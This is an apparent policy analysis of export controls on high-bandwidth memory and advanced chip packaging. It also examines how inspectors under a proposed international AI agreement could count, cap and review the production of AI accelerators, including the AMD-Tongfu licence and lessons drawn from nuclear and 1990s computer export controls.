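Export controls can stop future shipments of memory but can't recover knowledge a company has already sold. In 2016 AMD sold 85 percent of its two packaging plants, in Suzhou, China, and Penang, Malaysia, to affiliates of the Chinese packaging company Tongfu for about $371 million. A Chinese state investment fund provided roughly three quarters of the money.

AMD also gave the two plants a licence to use its packaging technology. Wilcox found the terms in Tongfu's filing with China's securities regulator. The licence is free, permanent and irrevocable, and it stays valid even if AMD sells its remaining stake. It applies only at those plants, but they can use the technology for any customer. The US committee that examines foreign investments for security risks did not review the sale, because packaging looked like routine, low-value work at the time.

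Tongfu isn't on BIS's list of approved packaging companies, and its Penang plant isn't eligible because its ultimate parent is Chinese. But the list governs shipments of advanced chips, and Wilcox finds nothing in US rules that restricts how Tongfu uses the licensed technology for customers other than AMD.

Wilcox found no public record of Tongfu using AMD's technology for another customer. The 2016 filing's passage on the former AMD plants names HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company, as an important customer. Tongfu has declined to say whether the Penang plant packages Huawei's AI chips. The licence covers older, basic techniques that are a foundation for advanced packaging but don't include a process equivalent to CoWoS. TSMC packaged AMD's own MI300X accelerator.

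The HBM rule also limits what Tongfu can do with the licence. Because Tongfu is a Chinese company, a memory maker needs US permission to supply HBM even to Tongfu's plant in Malaysia. Tongfu can use AMD's methods there indefinitely, but to package an AI accelerator for a Chinese customer it would need HBM from the stockpile, a Chinese maker or smugglers.

The United States could add Tongfu to the Entity List, but that would hurt AMD. AMD bought $1.5 billion of services from its joint venture with Tongfu in the first nine months of 2025, 25 percent more than a year earlier. Wilcox argues that no other supplier could take over that much packaging of AMD's main processors.

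### How long the HBM control can work

The best estimates suggest that the HBM rule will have its strongest effect from about 2027 until around 2030, though either date could be off by several years. Chinese companies' HBM stockpile would last until late 2026 if they built 600,000 chips a year, and CXMT's stock of tools would last until 2026 or 2027. Wang had expected the effects earlier, in late 2025 or 2026. If problems with logic or packaging slowed chip production, Chinese companies still have some memory left.

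How long the rule remains effective depends on CXMT. Wang's estimate of six to eight years from the end of 2024 would have CXMT matching the best HBM of 2024 between 2030 and 2032. AI Frontiers' estimate of three to four years from early 2026 would have it reaching the leaders' early-2026 level in 2029 or 2030. The leaders will have better memory by then, and the rule could still keep it from China. But the rule would no longer do much to limit how many ordinary AI chips China can make. That limit could weaken earlier if CXMT soon learns to make HBM3 reliably and converts more of its DRAM lines to HBM.

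Advance notice considerably delayed the rule's effect. Chinese companies had nine months of signals, then four weeks between announcement and compliance, which let them buy nearly twice as many stacks as AI Frontiers expected China to make in 2026. If sellers had been required to comply on the day of the announcement, the 7 million stacks reportedly sold in December 2024 would have stayed out of China, and the stockpile would have lasted less than a year at the same rate of use. AI Frontiers recommends issuing future controls with as little warning as possible, even if that somewhat reduces agreement with allies.

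## Monitoring and capping production under an international agreement

US export controls give no right to inspect factories in South Korea or Taiwan. An international agreement could give inspectors that access, and under several proposals they would track AI chips from the factory onwards. Some proposals would also limit how many chips companies make. Packaging plants are a natural place to count chips, because logic dies and HBM are joined there. Inspectors could count them whether or not either part is scarce, but counting gets harder as more companies and countries learn to package AI chips.

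### What the proposals ask of factories

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group that considers advanced AI an extinction risk, published a full draft treaty in 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban large training runs and keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored data centre. Article VI deals with chip production:

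- A technical body would monitor the fabrication of HBM and logic dies, then testing, packaging and assembly, and would follow each new chip until it reached a declared data centre.
- Any plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could.
- The coalition's Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could limit the number of AI chips made each year. The limit would leave room to replace ageing chips and expand modestly.

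The draft leaves the monitoring methods and the definition of an AI chip plant to future annexes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list methods that could fill the gap. Companies would register their production sites and document every transfer of components. Inspectors would visit fabs, install cameras, interview staff and audit inventories. Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspection as highly feasible and ready in under a year, but they assume political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and call their assumptions very optimistic. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate the readiness of fab inspections as only medium, meaning they would take significant effort to put into practice. The lower rating is more plausible while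 the annexes remain unwritten.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways of verifying them. Six include tracking chip production, three include fab inspections, and only two include production caps. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking is feasible because so few companies supply CoWoS, advanced logic, HBM and EUV machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production by closing only a handful of sites.

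This is a strong argument about what inspectors could physically do, but Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which they acknowledge may cause trouble before any technical limit does. The agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Aaron Scher co-wrote the first three, and Koopmanschap and Barten take much of their monitoring system from the MIRI draft.

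### Counting at a packaging plant

Inspectors could combine these methods into a monthly account of everything that enters and leaves a packaging plant:

1. The operator declares its sites, production lines and stocks of parts. Inspectors compare the building with its declared layout to look for hidden rooms.
2. HBM makers and logic fabs report their shipments directly to the inspectors, who count the stacks and dies on arrival.
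3. Inspectors count the finished packages that leave and record an identifier for each one.
4. They count the failed packages and watch the operator destroy them.
5. They count the parts still at the plant, then compare all the totals with the records of suppliers and customers.

For HBM, the account is

missing stacks = opening stock + stacks received − stacks in shipped packages − stacks in scrap − closing stock

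Inspectors can do the same calculation for logic dies. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies accounts of nuclear material in a similar way, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes. According to Baker, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under the IAEA's standard inspections.

The HBM account is the more useful of the two because its records come from different companies. TSMC makes most of the logic dies it packages, so it could falsify the records of both dies made and dies packaged by itself. To hide HBM, it would also need false records from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. This check doesn't work when Samsung packages its own memory with its own logic dies.

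Scrap needs close attention because failed packages can contain working memory. The MIRI draft treats broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and it bans salvaging parts without permission. The simple packages reportedly used to get HBM into China show that the risk is practical.

Stocks built up before monitoring begins matter too. The draft gives governments 120 days to submit a register of their larger groups of AI chips, but that register wouldn't show HBM that hasn't yet been packaged with a chip. If the estimates of China's HBM purchases before the US controls are right, inspectors who began counting at the HBM factories in 2025 would have missed 13 million stacks. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments may stockpile computing hardware if they expect a ban. A long negotiation would give them time to do so.

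### How yield limits the count

Suppose a plant processes 10,000 CoWoS wafers a month, each holding 16 B300-sized packages. It starts 160,000 packages a month, using 320,000 logic dies and 1.28 million HBM stacks. Inspectors count the parts used and the good packages shipped, but not the scrap, and they know only that the yield is between 93 and 97 percent (an assumed range).

An honest plant could then ship anything from 148,800 to 155,200 packages. A dishonest plant with a true yield of 97 percent could ship 148,800, report a yield of 93 percent, and keep 6,400 working accelerators. In general,

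packages that can be hidden = packages started × (highest plausible yield − lowest plausible yield)

If inspectors had only Epoch AI's range for the B200's packaging yield, 65 to 95 percent, the plant's operator could hide 48,000 packages a month. Chance variation is a much smaller problem, since at a constant yield of 95 percent the number of good packages would typically vary by only about 90 from month to month. The larger problem is that yields change with each new product and the operator knows them better than the inspectors do.

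Even the smaller figure of 6,400 is far too many under the MIRI draft. One B300 does about as much 8-bit arithmetic as two and a half H100s, so a group of seven would already exceed the limit for unmonitored chips. A year of diversion at this rate would yield the equivalent of 192,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites reliably detect data centres only above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so the owner could spread these chips over 20 sites, each small enough that satellites might miss it.

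Counting the scrap removes most of this uncertainty. The dishonest plant has reported 11,200 failed packages but has only 4,800.

| | Packages | Logic dies | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 160,000 | 320,000 | 1,280,000 |
| Shipped to declared customers | 148,800 | 297,600 | 1,190,400 |
| Scrap found by inspectors | 4,800 | 9,600 | 38,400 |
| Missing | 6,400 | 12,800 | 51,200 |

The remaining uncertainty comes from counting errors. If inspectors miscounted one stack in 10,000, they could miss 128 stacks a month, enough for 16 accelerators. The 1 percent tolerance in BIS's licence exception for older HBM would be much too loose, because it would allow 12,800 stacks a month to go missing, enough for 1,600 accelerators.

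The operator could try to fill the gap with dummies, meaning packages that contain blank silicon. Inspectors would then have to open some of the scrap, which costs the plant nothing because the packages are due for destruction anyway. Baker gives a formula for the number of items to check:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

Here p is the desired chance of finding at least one dummy, M is the number of dummies, and N is the total number of packages. With 6,400 dummies among 11,200 packages, checking three at random gives a better than 90 percent chance of finding one. With only 80 dummies among 8,000 packages, inspectors would have to check 230 for the same chance. If the operator made the same substitution every month, 50 checks a month would almost certainly expose it within a year, but by then the operator might have kept several hundred accelerators.

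HBM factories are harder to monitor than packaging plants. A memory maker could report good DRAM dies as scrap, or as ordinary memory, and build undeclared stacks from them. Baker suggests three ways to detect under-reported chip production: instruments on the machines, checks on purchases of materials, and permanent monitoring of everything that leaves the site. The last has a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let inspectors weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. But an HBM stack is about 11 millimetres square and less than a millimetre thick, so the 51,200 missing stacks would fit in a bucket without their trays. Instruments on the stacking machines would therefore be more useful than searches at the gate.

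Serial numbers are a weak safeguard once the chips leave the plant. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends that inspectors compare the numbers on chips in data centres with those reported to BIS. It also warns that companies can fake such inspections, citing the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Scher and Thiergart prefer an identifier that is hard to copy, such as a secret key stored in the chip, and estimate that a secure version would take one to three years to introduce.

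### Monitoring after the shortage ends

Inspectors' counts would remain valid in a glut of packaging or HBM, because they depend on access to every plant, not on scarcity. The claim that packaging and memory won't last as points of control is therefore wrong about monitoring if it rests just on the shortage ending.

Scarcity does make cheating harder. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests estimating a chip factory's maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines. This check works best when the factory is full. If a packaging plant with capacity for 10,000 wafers a month reports 6,000, it could secretly process another 4,000, enough for 64,000 packages, and stay within its physical limit. Inspectors would have to seal the idle machines or put instruments on them. The IAEA has long experience with seals and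 checks about 25,000 a year.

More suppliers would be a bigger problem for an agreement than more capacity. TSMC's partners and Intel are already taking on more advanced packaging, some of it outside Taiwan. Koopmanschap and Barten's premise that CoWoS has no alternative of comparable scale still holds but is weakening.

Paying for more inspectors would be easier than extending inspections to more countries and companies. A full inventory of a large nuclear plant can take ten inspectors up to 14 days. At that rate, a yearly inventory of TSMC's eleven packaging plants would take 1,540 inspector-days, and thirty plants would take 4,200. The IAEA already covers more than 700 nuclear facilities. But each additional country has to agree to inspections, and each additional company has its own records and trade secrets.

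Stopping production for inspections could cost far more than the inspectors' wages. Nuclear plants usually shut down for a full inventory. A 14-day shutdown each year would cut a packaging plant's output by nearly 4 percent, or about 5,000 wafers a month across TSMC's expected capacity at the end of 2026. Baker estimates that inspecting AI hardware would cost roughly as much as nuclear inspections or less, but he assumes that inspectors can verify fab output without stopping production. To do that, they would need to count output continuously from machine data and shipping records, and make surprise visits to check that neither has been falsified.

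Inspectors could miss a secret packaging plant more easily than a secret fab, since the plant could occupy a converted building and wouldn't need EUV machines. But it would still need logic dies and HBM. If inspectors count both where they are made, they will notice missing parts even if they never find the plant. As packaging spreads to more companies, an agreement should rely more on counts at HBM factories and logic fabs, and use packaging plants mainly to check those counts.

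HBM production is likely to stay concentrated for longer, though perhaps not long enough for monitoring that relies on chips securely recording their own use. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes hardware rules practical is closing. He cites estimates that such chips need 18 months to four years of development and another four years to become widespread. Work begun in April 2026, when he published the paper, would therefore put them into widespread use between late 2031 and 2034. By then CXMT may have caught up with the leaders' early-2026 HBM. Factory counts are available sooner, and Barnett considers them much easier than finding chips after their sale. He also expects that governments would struggle to restore tracking once production had spread.

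### Caps, idle factories and withdrawal

A cap on production doesn't remove the ability to produce. Suppose a country can make 50,000 accelerators a month but a treaty limits it to 10,000. If it withdraws, it can make an extra 40,000 a month as soon as it has enough dies and memory. With parts in stock, the first extra accelerators would be ready in about two months, because packaging and final testing take that long.

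This is why the MIRI draft restricts chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips. A coalition member could normally buy AI chips from another member, as long as the technical body tracked them. Buying equipment would require the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which would consider whether the buyer might divert it or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues are especially worried about a country that joins, builds an AI chip industry with other members' help and then withdraws.

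The reasoning is sound, because AI chips usually last only a few years while a factory can keep replacing them. A country that imported 500,000 accelerators before withdrawing would have a large but ageing stock. If it had instead imported equipment to make 50,000 a month, it would match that number in ten months and could keep producing more. The restriction would work better for lithography and DRAM tools than for packaging tools, some of which come from small Taiwanese firms that newcomers could more easily imitate. But packaging tools are of little use for AI without a supply of dies and HBM.

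The same provision requires the Council's consent for equipment transfers even within or between member countries, so China could block ASML's deliveries to other members' fabs. It would also cause serious difficulties in Taiwan, which might not be a member. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Equipment sales to non-members would normally be refused, so TSMC's expansion could stop unless the arrangement exempted the company.

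The rule also does nothing about factories that countries already have. For now, the split of production between countries offers some protection, because Taiwan depends heavily on Korean HBM and the United States makes little memory. That protection is weakening as companies build more complete supply chains in single countries. The memory and packaging plants planned in Idaho, Indiana and Arizona would let the United States make more accelerators after withdrawing from the agreement, even though each company had an ordinary commercial reason to build there.

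Barnett and colleagues describe a simpler alternative, a global halt to new AI chip production. They rate the readiness of verified fab shutdowns as high, since rivals could watch a closed plant by satellite and monitor its electricity use. Closing CoWoS and HBM stacking lines would harm other industries less than closing logic fabs, which also make phone processors. But dies could pile up while the packaging lines were closed, and a government could restart the lines quickly.

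Scher and colleagues prefer to let monitored production continue because existing kinds of AI are useful. They acknowledge that this leaves less time to respond if a country breaks the agreement. If existing chips and the supply chain were dismantled, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas a country with working factories could start making unmonitored chips at once. Nobody has a reliable estimate for the cases in between. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how long secret AI chip development would take from various starting points as an open research question.

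### Trade secrets, consent and non-members

Inspectors would learn far more about TSMC's packaging than the company publishes. Monthly counts would reveal yields, customers' orders and sometimes a company's sales before investors knew them. By opening scrap, inspectors could see how a new package is laid out. Some inspectors would also come from the United States and China, which have competing chip companies such as Micron and CXMT.

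Baker finds that governments accepted comparable intrusions in nuclear arms control. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Commercial rivalry was a concern in those negotiations too. An international body could reduce the risk by keeping the detailed accounts itself and telling governments only whether the accounts balance. But the MIRI draft also lets the United States and China verify compliance separately, and each may demand the underlying data.

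Checking designs is more sensitive than counting packages. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that the few companies able to make advanced chips already see much of their customers' designs, so inspectors could work through those companies. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country examine the designs under strict security. Inspectors counting production could avoid most of this sensitivity by recording only the number and type of dies in each package.

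Host governments would also have to keep allowing the inspections. Wasil and colleagues note that on-site methods can depend on permission from the country under suspicion. The IAEA's standard agreements require 24 hours' notice for some inspections, and its stronger agreements can reduce this to two hours. A packaging plant could move a box of undeclared HBM within two hours, so cameras and machine records would have to cover the time before the inspectors arrived.

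Countries outside the agreement would be harder to deal with. The draft would normally deny them AI chips and chipmaking equipment, which gives them a reason to join. Denial would have less effect on a country that already had its own logic, memory and packaging companies. China is the clearest case, which is one reason the draft makes it a founding member. If China stayed out, nobody could count the HBM that CXMT stacked or make an unmonitored Chinese plant stop work.

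The nuclear record shows that inspections are weakest at finding undeclared facilities. The IAEA has investigated such facilities in four countries, and three of those investigations began mainly because of tips from national intelligence agencies. An AI chip agreement would probably need similar help to find secret factories. Many chips would also already be in circulation when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that companies had made 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to a particular owner. Inspectors could not find the other 4.5 million by counting output at HBM and packaging plants, even if their count were perfect.

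## Choosing thresholds and review dates for a rule

If governments capped CoWoS capacity at its level in the year their talks began, and took three years to agree, actual capacity could be almost six times the cap when the cap took effect. A cap based on total DRAM capacity would become outdated more slowly. Negotiators can choose a quantity that changes slowly, let the limit move with the technology, or set early dates for revising it. The United States tried versions of all these approaches when it controlled computer exports in the 1990s, with poor results.

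### The objection that AI changes too fast

Many people doubt that international rules can keep up with AI. *The Moral Check* (2026) calls this the pacing problem, a term it traces to Collingridge (1980) and Marchant and colleagues (2011). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Some current rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Developers can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, so a model below the threshold may do what only models above it could do when lawmakers set the threshold.

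The usual reply is that factories change more slowly than software. Koopmanschap and Barten base their version on the small number of suppliers. They also expect hidden data centres to become too small to find if better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for dangerous training. Inspectors who already track every new chip from the factory could keep their method, because a secret fab for advanced AI chips would still be too large and complex to build, at least for the next few years.

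Growth rates partly support this reply. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. After three years at that rate, the largest training runs would be 125 times a limit set at the original level. CoWoS capacity growing at 80 percent a year would be 5.8 times its original level over the same period, so a limit based on hardware would be much more stable than one based on training compute, though it would still go out of date.

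### How long rules take

US export controls reached HBM in December 2024, 26 months after BIS restricted AI chips. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes the HBM rule as closing a gap in both the October 2022 chip rules and their revision a year later. BIS gave sellers only four weeks to comply with most of the HBM rule.

Chip designers adapted faster than BIS did. Epoch AI dates NVIDIA's A800, a version of the A100 that complied with the new limits, to the same month as the first rule. BIS banned it a year later. The H20 followed in February 2024, four months after the second rule, and remained permitted until April 2025.

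Arms control talks have taken longer. According to FAS, the United States and the Soviet Union began the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) in November 1969 and signed two agreements two and a half years later, in May 1972. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* reports that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side to 200 interceptors, later 100, and that the Interim Agreement capped long-range missiles on land and in submarines. Only two governments had to agree, and they checked compliance by satellite, without inspectors on the ground. An agreement that sent inspectors into chip factories in several countries could easily take longer, unless a crisis sped up the talks.

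During thirty months of talks, TSMC could plan and open roughly two successive rounds of new CoWoS lines in existing buildings. Memory makers could go through at least two yearly contract rounds and move wafers to HBM in each, but a DRAM fab begun after the talks opened would probably not be at full output when the talks ended. Almost all the leading-edge logic capacity at the end would come from fabs already under way at the start, so negotiators could list those fabs by name.

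At the growth rates in recent forecasts, total DRAM output would still rise by more than 60 percent in thirty months, and leading-edge logic capacity by about 75 percent. ASML would remain the only maker of EUV machines but would make many more of them. The hardware reply is therefore much stronger for rules about who makes a component and where than for rules about how much they make, though in packaging the list of companies is changing too.

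### How a cap ages during negotiation

Suppose negotiators cap CoWoS production at the capacity of the year in which they start, and the cap takes effect t years later. If capacity grows by a fraction g each year, then

capacity when the cap starts / cap = (1 + g)^t

The table uses three years of talks. Its last column adds the effect of better chips, using the finding in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) that the 16-bit computing speed of AI chips rises by about 38 percent a year.

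| Capacity growth per year | Similar to | Capacity when the cap starts | Cut needed to meet the cap | Computing power produced per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | CoWoS, 2022–2027 | 5.8 times the cap | 83% | 15 times the original level |
| 40% | CoWoS plans for 2027–2028 | 2.7 times | 64% | 7.2 times |
| 20% | All DRAM, 2027–2028 | 1.7 times | 42% | 4.5 times |

The fastest case is realistic, since TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026 will probably be nine times what it was three years earlier. A cap fixed at the end-2023 level would then require an 89 percent cut. Governments with large chip industries would probably not accept that, and companies would have spent billions on lines they could not use. A cap this old would probably fail through renegotiation or exemptions before anyone broke it.

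The last column assumes that the number of packages grows as fast as the number of wafers. This overstates growth somewhat, because packages are getting larger and fewer fit on each wafer. But the result agrees with Epoch AI's separate finding that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which compounds to nearly 16-fold over three years. The chips in leading supercomputers improve faster than average, by about 60 percent a year according to Pilz and colleagues. At that rate, the three figures would be 24, 11 and 7.

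A fixed cap on packages allows more computing power as chips improve. If companies made the same number of accelerators every year for five years, the computing power they produced annually would rise fivefold if each accelerator's performance improved by 38 percent a year, or tenfold at 60 percent. The cap can therefore start out too strict for manufacturers and become too loose for its purpose within a few years.

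SALT I had a similar weakness. It froze the number of missile launchers but let both countries put more warheads on each missile, and the number of warheads kept growing. *SALT Treaties* blames this on a delay of about a year in opening the talks, during which the United States successfully tested missiles whose warheads could strike separate targets.

The SALT negotiators avoided an outdated baseline by counting launchers already under construction. According to NTI, the ban on starting new land-based launchers ran from 1 July 1972, five weeks after the signing. A chip agreement could likewise cap whatever capacity exists when governments sign. But each country would then gain by building as much as possible during the talks, and packaging lines can be added quickly enough for this to matter. Chinese companies reacted similarly to advance notice of the 2024 rule, buying HBM ahead of it.

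A compromise is to set the cap at capacity when the talks start and let it rise at a set rate. If the cap rose 20 percent a year and capacity grew 40 percent a year, after three years capacity would be 2.7 times the original level and the cap 1.7 times. Companies would have to cut output by 37 percent, compared with 64 percent under the fixed cap, and would gain nothing by building faster.

### Which quantity to name

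| Quantity | What speaks for it | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | There are few, they take years to build, and inspectors can visit them | HBM goes to plants that are not on the list, or listed plants produce much more |
| Wafers | Companies already plan and count capacity in them | Each wafer yields more computing power, or more wafers carry chips other than accelerators |
| Memory bandwidth | It covers chips with any kind of memory | Sales of chips just below the limit rise, or buyers combine many of them |
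| Finished computing power | It is closest to what most rules are meant to limit | Chips do more useful work than their rated speed suggests |

A list of sites is useful for deciding where inspectors should go, but it is a poor basis for limiting output. If a treaty limited the number of plants, companies would have an incentive to build very large ones like TSMC's AP8.

Wafers are a better unit for a limit than packages, because packages keep getting larger. A package twice as large uses about twice as much of a wafer allowance, so the limit covers chip improvements that come from size, but not those that come from denser circuits or better designs.

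A limit on the memory bandwidth of each chip could fail the way US controls on computer exports did in the 1990s. Those controls required licences for machines above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that people had linked ordinary, uncontrolled computers into clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the newest licensing threshold for China and Russia. Governments could guard against this by also limiting the total bandwidth of the chips a country or company receives.

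Measuring the computing power of finished chips reveals changes that counting packages does not. Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Average computing power per chip therefore rose by about a fifth.

Computing power is hard to define. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the gap came entirely from using each operation more efficiently, a rule that held 8-bit computing capacity constant would still have let agent capacity grow by 77 percent.

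Changing the unit later can take years. GAO reported in December 2000 that MTOPS was outdated, but the expert panel that worked on a replacement did not meet until 2004, according to GAO's follow-up. By the time GAO published *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* in 2006, the government had switched to weighted teraflops. An agreement should therefore specify from the start who may change the unit and how.

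### Fixed limits and indexed limits

A fixed number is easy to understand and hard to manipulate, but governments often have to change it. The United States revised its computer thresholds five times between 1993 and August 2000. For civilian buyers in China and Russia, the licensing threshold was 7,000 MTOPS in January 1996. In January 2002 the President raised the threshold for such countries from 85,000 to 190,000, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). That is a 27-fold increase in six years, or 73 percent a year, close to the recent growth of CoWoS. Because the threshold grew at a fairly steady rate, officials could have written a growth rate into the rule instead of updating the number by hand.

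An indexed limit changes by formula, so the choice of index matters. Forecasts make a bad index. In June 2025, DIGITIMES projected that TSMC would have 88,000 wafers per month of CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026, up 26 percent in a year. TSMC is now likely to have about 130,000. A limit set from the projection would be about a third below that figure after 18 months.

Basing a cap on measured capacity is more accurate, but it lets companies raise their own limit. If a treaty let TSMC use half of its CoWoS capacity, TSMC could raise its permitted output by adding lines. The cap would grow as fast as the industry, only ever holding output to half of capacity. The sign of failure would be companies building lines they had no permission to use.

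Indexing to the computing power of each package avoids that problem. To keep the total constant, the agreement would allow

packages per year = permitted computing power / computing power per package

If computing per package rises 38 percent a year, the number of packages allowed falls by 28 percent a year. A country permitted a million packages at the start could make 525,000 after two years and 380,000 after three. Designers could keep the number up by making weaker chips. They could also design chips that score low on the official measure but perform well in practice, so the formula needs occasional checks against real workloads.

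Governments can also index a rule to market conditions. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a US policy that requires companies exporting H200s to China to show that their sales won't reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. This condition is reasonable if the aim is to protect American buyers during a shortage, but it would limit China's computing power least in a glut, when nearly every sale would qualify.

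### How often to review a limit

The growth rate gives a rough review interval. If negotiators can tolerate capacity drifting a fraction a above the level they assumed, they need to review the limit within

review interval = ln(1 + a) / ln(1 + g)

If a rule can tolerate 50 percent growth in capacity between reviews, it needs a review after 8 months at 80 percent annual growth, 14 months at 40 percent and 27 months at 20 percent. A CoWoS limit would need review about once a year even at the slower pace TSMC plans for 2028, while every two years would be enough for a limit on total DRAM capacity.

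Reviews should also be close enough together that, if a factory is approved just after one review, governments can act on the next before the factory starts producing. TSMC can add a CoWoS line in as little as 12 months, so if governments need six months to decide, they would have to review packaging every six months. For a logic fab that takes two years to build, the interval would be 18 months.

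Slow decisions can take up the whole interval between one threshold change and the next. In February 2000 the President raised the threshold from 6,500 to 12,500 MTOPS for computer sales to countries such as China, above which American exporters had to notify the government. By law Congress had six months to consider the change. At the end of August, about when the new threshold took effect, the President announced that it would rise again to 28,000 after another six-month wait.

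In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues would let governments change the thresholds for training computation after the treaty takes effect. They want as few countries as possible to have a say in changes. Both choices would make the agreement easier to revise. But if the same approach applied to production limits, the United States and China could change the limits on factories in Taiwan and South Korea without those governments' consent. Taiwan and South Korea might then be less willing to admit inspectors.

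Setting a review date doesn't guarantee a review. The US Defense Department was supposed to update its lists of militarily critical technologies every four years, but GAO found them largely out of date, as FreightWaves' *GAO* reports. Staff at the programme responsible explained that companies took part only voluntarily. Officials stopped using lists they considered too broad and too old. A chip agreement could require companies to supply the data, and could specify what happens if a review is missed. For a cap, the safest default is probably to adjust it automatically by formula, since neither ending it suddenly nor freezing it indefinitely would suit all the members.

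### Triggers for an early review

Some changes are too important to leave until the next scheduled review. A trigger starts a review when something measurable happens, such as a new supplier passing a set share of the market. It requires little work while nothing changes, and governments can agree on it before they know which company it will affect.

The definition has to be exact. Under the older computer controls, the executive branch raised the thresholds on the grounds that computers were "widely available" and therefore "uncontrollable". Johnson (2000), a GAO official, told Congress in *Export Controls* that no law or regulation defined either term. GAO could confirm that faster computers were becoming easier to get, but not that they had become impossible to control.

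A usable trigger for HBM might start a review once companies outside the agreement had shipped more than 5 percent of the world's HBM, in gigabytes, over four consecutive quarters. Using a full year matters because quarterly figures fluctuate, which is why Epoch AI considers its annual estimates more reliable. Forecast Chinese production in 2026 is about 4 percent of world output, so a review would already be close. For packaging, a trigger set at 10 percent of world capacity being outside TSMC would probably have started a review during 2026, even if the OSATs had added only half the capacity that investors cited by TrendForce expected.

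Shipments are a late signal, because a supplier that is shipping already has a working factory. Governments could get earlier warning from tool deliveries, or from a chip designer's approval of a new supplier's memory. They could also watch for HBM purchases that can't be matched to any known chip. A trigger on such purchases would have caught China's stockpiling in late 2024 while it was still under way.

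Members would know a trigger was failing if they spent more time disputing market shares than holding the review, or if a growing supplier's reported share stayed just below the limit. A company could keep its reported share down by splitting production among affiliates. Counting shares by ultimate parent company would make that harder.

### Pairing a fast anchor with a slow one

Inspectors can use packaging output to estimate how many accelerators are being made now, but it is a poor guide to capacity three years ahead. Fabs and EUV machines are a good guide to that future capacity but show little about current accelerator production. An agreement could therefore limit the number of finished packages and review that limit every six months. It could also keep a register of EUV machines, DRAM fabs and leading-edge logic fabs, updated only when someone builds or moves one.

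EUV machines suit a register because they are few and expensive, at more than $150 million each according to equipment vendors cited by TrendForce. Each machine could have its own entry listing its location and owner. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chipmaking equipment alongside chips, because that would still help if smaller secret fabs became practical.

Governments could also tie a rule to the construction of large data centres, which is slow. Epoch AI estimates that companies need about two years to build one that uses a gigawatt of power, so most sites of that size opening in 2028 should already be under construction or in planning. Governments could compare expected chip deliveries with the space being built for them.

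The pairing fails if the two counts diverge and nobody can explain why. For example, inspectors might find that a country's registered fabs could supply twice as many logic dies as its packaging plants reported using. The fabs might be using the remaining capacity to make phone processors, but the extra dies might also be stockpiled or sent to an undeclared packaging plant. The register would also reveal little about Chinese manufacturers, who make chips without EUV machines, so for China it would have to cover older lithography machines and the tools that stack HBM.

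### Short-lived anchors for temporary measures

A rule that needs to last only one year can still rest on a component that will lose its value as a control point in two. Barnett argues that nobody knows how far AI hardware can spread before governments lose the ability to restrain its use, or can tell before training what a new model will be able to do. He therefore recommends acting early rather than waiting for clearer signals. The ageing calculation supports him on one point, since an immediate freeze at current capacity requires no cut in output, while the same cap imposed after three years of talks could require a cut of 64 to 83 percent.

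A short freeze could have a large effect. TSMC plans to expand from about 130,000 to at least 200,000 wafers per month during 2027. If it added this capacity evenly through the year, a freeze lasting all of 2027 would prevent the packaging of about 420,000 wafers, enough for about 6 million B300-sized accelerators at a 90 percent yield. The real reduction would be smaller, because memory and logic are also in short supply and some work would go to Intel and the OSATs.

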